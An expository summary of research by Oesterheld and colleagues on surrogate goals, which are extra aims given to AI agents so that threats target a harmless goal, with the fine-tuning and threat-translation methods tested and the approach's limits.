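Oesterheld and colleagues tested a way to make conflict less harmful when the target of a threat might refuse to give in. A surrogate goal is an extra aim given to an AI agent so that threats will target that aim. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could build his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but Bob suffers no harm if his agent refuses and she carries it out.

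The team tried several ways of making a model respond to both kinds of threat the same way. Fine-tuning the model on examples and having it translate threats both worked much better than instructing it. In the translation method, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and answered the translation in a separate context with no sign that the original threat was harmless. This method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

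Unlike reputation, a surrogate goal doesn't depend on later encounters or an audience. It also leaves Alice, the threatener, no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, whereas she would if Bob bound his agent to refuse threats. But Alice has to believe that the agent cares whether she burns money, which brings back the problem of inspection. She also has to choose the surrogate threat over the original one, which the researchers suggest Bob could encourage by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original.

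A surrogate goal does not help a causal reasoner that will certainly concede to a single threat, because nobody carries out the threat. It helps people whose agents sometimes refuse, including agents that refuse in order to protect a reputation. Such an agent would still treat each refusal as a loss, and threateners could still learn from its refusals, but the person it acts for would be spared the harm. When the agent gives in, that person loses as much as they would without the surrogate goal.
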